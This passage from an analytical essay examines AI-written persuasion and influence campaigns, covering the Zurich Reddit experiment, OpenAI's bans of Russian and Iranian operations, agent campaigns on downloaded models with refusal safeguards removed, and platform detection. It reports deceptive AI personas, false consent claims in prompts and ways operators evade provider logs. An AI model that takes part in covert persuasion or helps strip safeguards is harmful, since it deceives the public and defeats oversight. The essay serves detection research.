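| Community-tuned | 9% | 5–14% | 89% | 75% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% | – | – |

Regular users here are those who wrote at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Experts are regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

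The tuned model won deltas about three times as often as people did, but only about half as often as the generic and personalised conditions. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, it won about 14 deltas, compared with about 27 for generic and 29 for personalised. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between tuned and generic about one time in 25, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

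Tuning may not be the cause, because the generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1, while the tuned replies came from GPT-4o alone. The tournament may have had better candidates to choose from when three models supplied them. A fair test would have compared tuned and untuned GPT-4o.

It is also possible that imitation weakened the arguments. Long, orderly answers make a chatbot easy to spot on Twitter, but they may be what someone wants after asking strangers for counterarguments. The tuned model had learned from the forum's most successful comments and still did worse than models that did not imitate the forum's members. An operator may therefore need one model for blending in and another for persuading people.

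The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That rate, 7.7%, is lower than the rate in any of the three conditions. The abstract covers only 478 observations because it excludes posts that were later deleted, and the researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running. The larger total probably includes follow-up replies and comments on the deleted posts.

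### What weakens the result

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, so the deletions removed 55% of the data. Posters who found the replies annoying or unconvincing may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would have inflated the success rate. But even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the success rate across the three conditions would have been about 7%, still more than double the human rate.

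The human figure is a weak benchmark for a different reason. It averages over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who quickly wrote a single sentence, whereas the AI's comment had ranked above 15 others. The system also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Regular users are a fairer comparison, and the tuned model did well against them but not exceptionally.

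A delta shows that the poster acknowledged a good point, but not that the new opinion lasted a week or that people would change their minds in a forum where they hadn't asked to hear the other side. The accounts also lied about themselves. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* mentions accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Such false testimony can persuade regardless of the quality of the argument, and the published results do not separate the effects of the two.

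The claim most relevant to detection is that members never raised concerns about AI during the experiment. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma. This is good evidence that the comments did not look obviously artificial in one busy forum. However, nobody had asked members to look for machine text, and the forum's strict civility rules may have discouraged them from voicing suspicions, so the experiment did not test whether they could detect it. The claim also covers all three conditions together, so it does not show whether tuning made the accounts harder to spot.

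Reddit's automated filters reportedly shadowbanned 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holder. Neither the abstract nor the reports by The Decoder and Retraction Watch mention this figure, so it remains unconfirmed. If the figure is right, Reddit, which could see how the accounts behaved, caught most of them even though they fooled the forum's members.

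The researchers exposed the accounts themselves by writing to the moderators after they had finished collecting data. OpenAI or a partner could have known earlier. OpenAI has never released GPT-4o's weights, so the tuning must have taken place on one of their servers, which would have handled both the training comments and the requests for replies.

### The argument over consent

The moderators called the experiment unauthorised and accused the researchers of psychological manipulation. They objected to the false identities, the guesses about members' personal characteristics and the disclosure, which came too late for anyone to refuse. According to The Decoder, the moderators also said the team had moved to personalised arguments without a new ethics review. The Decoder also reports that the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

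The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said telling members would have made the study unfeasible. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but it judged the risks minimal and suppressing the findings disproportionate.

The researchers have a point that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, and paid participants in an online survey are a poor substitute for people defending opinions they really hold. That explains why they didn't warn each poster, but not why they didn't ask the moderators. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers who approach it beforehand. OpenAI had tested its own models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. This put no member at risk, but it couldn't show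 whether the original posters would change their minds.

The commission's view of the risk also seems too narrow. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A loss of trust would harm the whole forum, including members who never talked to one of the accounts. The team eventually decided not to publish and withdrew public access to the abstract, though Retraction Watch had kept a copy.

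### A fake institute and seven fake journalists

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. Neither operation depended mainly on fake members of online communities.

The Russian group, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", focused on Latin America and mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It apparently controlled a "Social Research Center" through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, it hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these local employees' own research.

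The operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work, such as writing reports to an unidentified superior about what they had achieved. They also used it for some fake leaked documents and for audio recording scripts. A few of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

In one report, the operators said they had used a fake email address to pose as the regional education authority and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet did report one such event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

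Because of that response, OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. It was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating deserves some caution because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their claims against press reports. A politician's reaction also doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

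The Iranian group, "Bogus Bylines", relied more on generated language. It invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names, published or republished by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write prose this publishable.

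The same group also used the same model to generate batches of social media comments, so its articles and comments make a useful comparison. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 but the comments, which attracted few likes or replies, only Category 2. Fluent text reached readers when an established outlet carried it and mostly went unread when unknown accounts posted it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years, which fits the argument that a lack of reach, rather than a lack of realism, limits most operations.

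### What a model provider can see

Readers of a persona's post see fluent English, while the company that runs the model also sees the request that produced it. The requests were mostly in Russian in the Russian case and mostly in Persian in the Iranian case, and both groups connected through VPNs. Many honest people ask for help in their own language and use a VPN, but these facts become incriminating alongside a request to write as an American student or a memo to a superior about the previous month's fake documents.

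An earlier Chinese operation left similar evidence. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts whose users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and requested posts criticising data centres, written as if by Americans of various backgrounds. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the operators requested code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and had ChatGPT polish their work reports. Operators in a related group specified that content attacking US tariffs should leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping, and include only President Trump.

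Provider logs can therefore contain evidence of intent, which none of the three families of public cue provides. A similarity network might show that 40 accounts promote the same article, but a memo that describes them as a campaign is nearly an admission of intent. Linvill said the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, like everyone else, and that "in this case it helped get them caught".

The logs are much less informative about what happens after the text leaves the chat. A provider has to search the platforms to find out whether anyone posted it, under what name and to what effect. It may also hold only part of the record, because each provider sees only its own step when an operation uses several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly do this, and describes a probably Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for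 other companies' video generators.

An operator can also avoid the logs entirely by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. The developer publishes the weights of such a model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The requests and replies stay on the operator's machines, so the developer cannot tell who is using the model and has no account to ban. The operator can also alter the model, for instance to remove its tendency to refuse. Someone who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company still leaves records there, but an intelligence service can easily afford its own computers.

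### Agents on downloaded models

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run campaigns using hundreds of AI agents on openly available Chinese models. According to unnamed US officials and security researchers, the agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted from them and coordinated their messages with little human help. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse.

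Investigators caught these campaigns without a model provider's logs. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), an abridged version of the investigation, US intelligence, large technology companies and security experts traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to the two states and two Israeli campaigns to private firms. This is evidence against the idea that detection collapses once operators run their own models, though not strong evidence, because the same sources called the campaigns crude. The investigators also did not identify the cues they had used, so outsiders cannot tell whether timing, ties or equipment gave the agents away.

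It is also uncertain how autonomous the agents were. The Iranian campaign in the investigation had nearly 80,000 followers, and its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, attacked Republicans with memes and tagged journalists and politicians. This closely matches a network that Meta had removed in August. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the network had 35 accounts and roughly 79,400 followers. The two are probably the same, although neither report confirms it. But Meta said only that the operators had used AI for some of the content, including memes, and Axios judged the tactics not especially novel. People could easily run 35 accounts by hand. Perhaps the officials knew more than Meta published, or perhaps "autonomous" describes other parts of the campaign better than this one.

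Meta estimated that the network had moderate reach, which is unusual for a state-backed campaign. Its followers had gathered around meme accounts on Instagram, so they may have followed them for the jokes. The operators also wrote to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, but none accepted.

The better documented Israeli case involves IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its AI agents commented on posts about Israel's coming election and published material both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that co-founder Maor Sellek called this defensive research with the Chinese model DeepSeek. He said the company does not run influence campaigns and the comments had not been very successful.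 He also conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). Arguing for both sides fits a technical trial better than a campaign for one candidate, though it would also fit a demonstration for customers or an attempt to inflame the debate.

Sellek also said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked. This differs from the general description, in which agents open their own accounts, and it matters for detection because bought accounts keep their old histories. The rest may have failed because the platforms blocked them or because the seller cheated.

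### What the platforms hold

Platforms can see every login, although they never see the prompts used to generate posts. The Iranian network removed in August connected only through proxy and hosting services in the United States and Canada. This hid the operators' location, but it was unusual for accounts posing as students and graphic designers in San Diego and Atlanta.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) gives the most direct official statement on whether such evidence still works, concluding that behavioural detection remains effective against operations that use AI. Meta could identify some form of generative AI in every network the report describes, which was not the case a year earlier. One Russian network gave its personas matching photos, videos, biographies and research articles. A commercial operation based in Israel connected its accounts to an AI company's service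 and mass-produced comments that fitted the posts they answered.

Meta is well placed to know, and its conclusion agrees with the laboratory finding that language is the easiest cue to remove. But it can report only on the networks it caught, and it has an interest in saying that its defences work. Meta shares technical indicators from these cases with other researchers, who can use them to look for the same operators elsewhere but not to repeat its investigation.

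X published far less about the 200,000-account bot farm it said it had taken down. The few accounts it singled out had argued, among other things, that data centres raise household electricity bills, a concern that many real Americans share. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or the reach of the posts. X's announcement may well be accurate, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a language model wrote any of the posts, and they can learn almost nothing from it about detection.

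Governments can disclose much more. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts that belonged to a Russian bot farm. It said that a senior editor at the state broadcaster RT had organised the work and that the software used AI to create fictitious profiles, many of them supposedly American. The operators had used the two domains for the email addresses behind their accounts. This link did not depend on how well the profiles were written, so a better language model would not have removed it.

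| Case | What AI did | Who held the main evidence | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bot farm, 2024 | Created profiles | US investigators and X | 968 accounts; audience unclear |
| Zurich experiment, 2024–25 | Wrote the arguments | The researchers | 137 deltas |
| Dark Clark, 2026 | Mostly wrote internal reports | OpenAI | Press in two countries; a politician's response |
| Bogus Bylines, 2026 | Polished articles, wrote comments | OpenAI | Almost 100 articles; little response to comments |
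| Iranian meme network, 2026 | Made some content; perhaps ran accounts | Meta | About 79,400 followers |
| IntelEye, 2026 | Ran accounts and commented | Platforms and US officials | About 1,000 working accounts; little success, by its own account |
| X's bot farm, 2026 | Unknown | X | Undisclosed |

Outside readers could sometimes have spotted a fake themselves. The International Burke Institute, the fake research institute in the operation that Brandt described, listed on its website at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of it. Anyone could have discovered this by emailing one of them, without a detector or platform data. Fake institutes and bylines need a public history, which contains claims that someone can check.

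### Whether anyone has used a community-tuned model

None of these operations is known to have used a community-tuned model. Their operators used ordinary ChatGPT accounts, an AI company's commenting service or downloaded models with the safeguards removed. Those who used downloaded models came closest, since people who can alter a model's safeguards could probably also tune it on a forum's posts. But removing safeguards doesn't teach a model how cyclists or dieters talk, and the reports do not describe any training on a community's writing.

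That absence is weak evidence, because posts from a tuned model carry no label, and if the operator trained the model on private hardware, no provider would have a record of it. Investigators might learn of one only from a seized computer, a leak or an employee who discloses it. Tuning on a provider's service would be easier to discover, because the operator would have to upload the community's posts.

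Operators may also have had little reason to tune a model to a community. Dark Clark got its widest coverage through a fake email address, and Bogus Bylines got its articles published in ordinary journalistic English. A community-tuned model would be more useful to an operation that wanted to spend months in one forum and be accepted as a regular. Such an operation would be small, slow and hard to notice, with few of the press stories and large follower counts that drew attention to the others.
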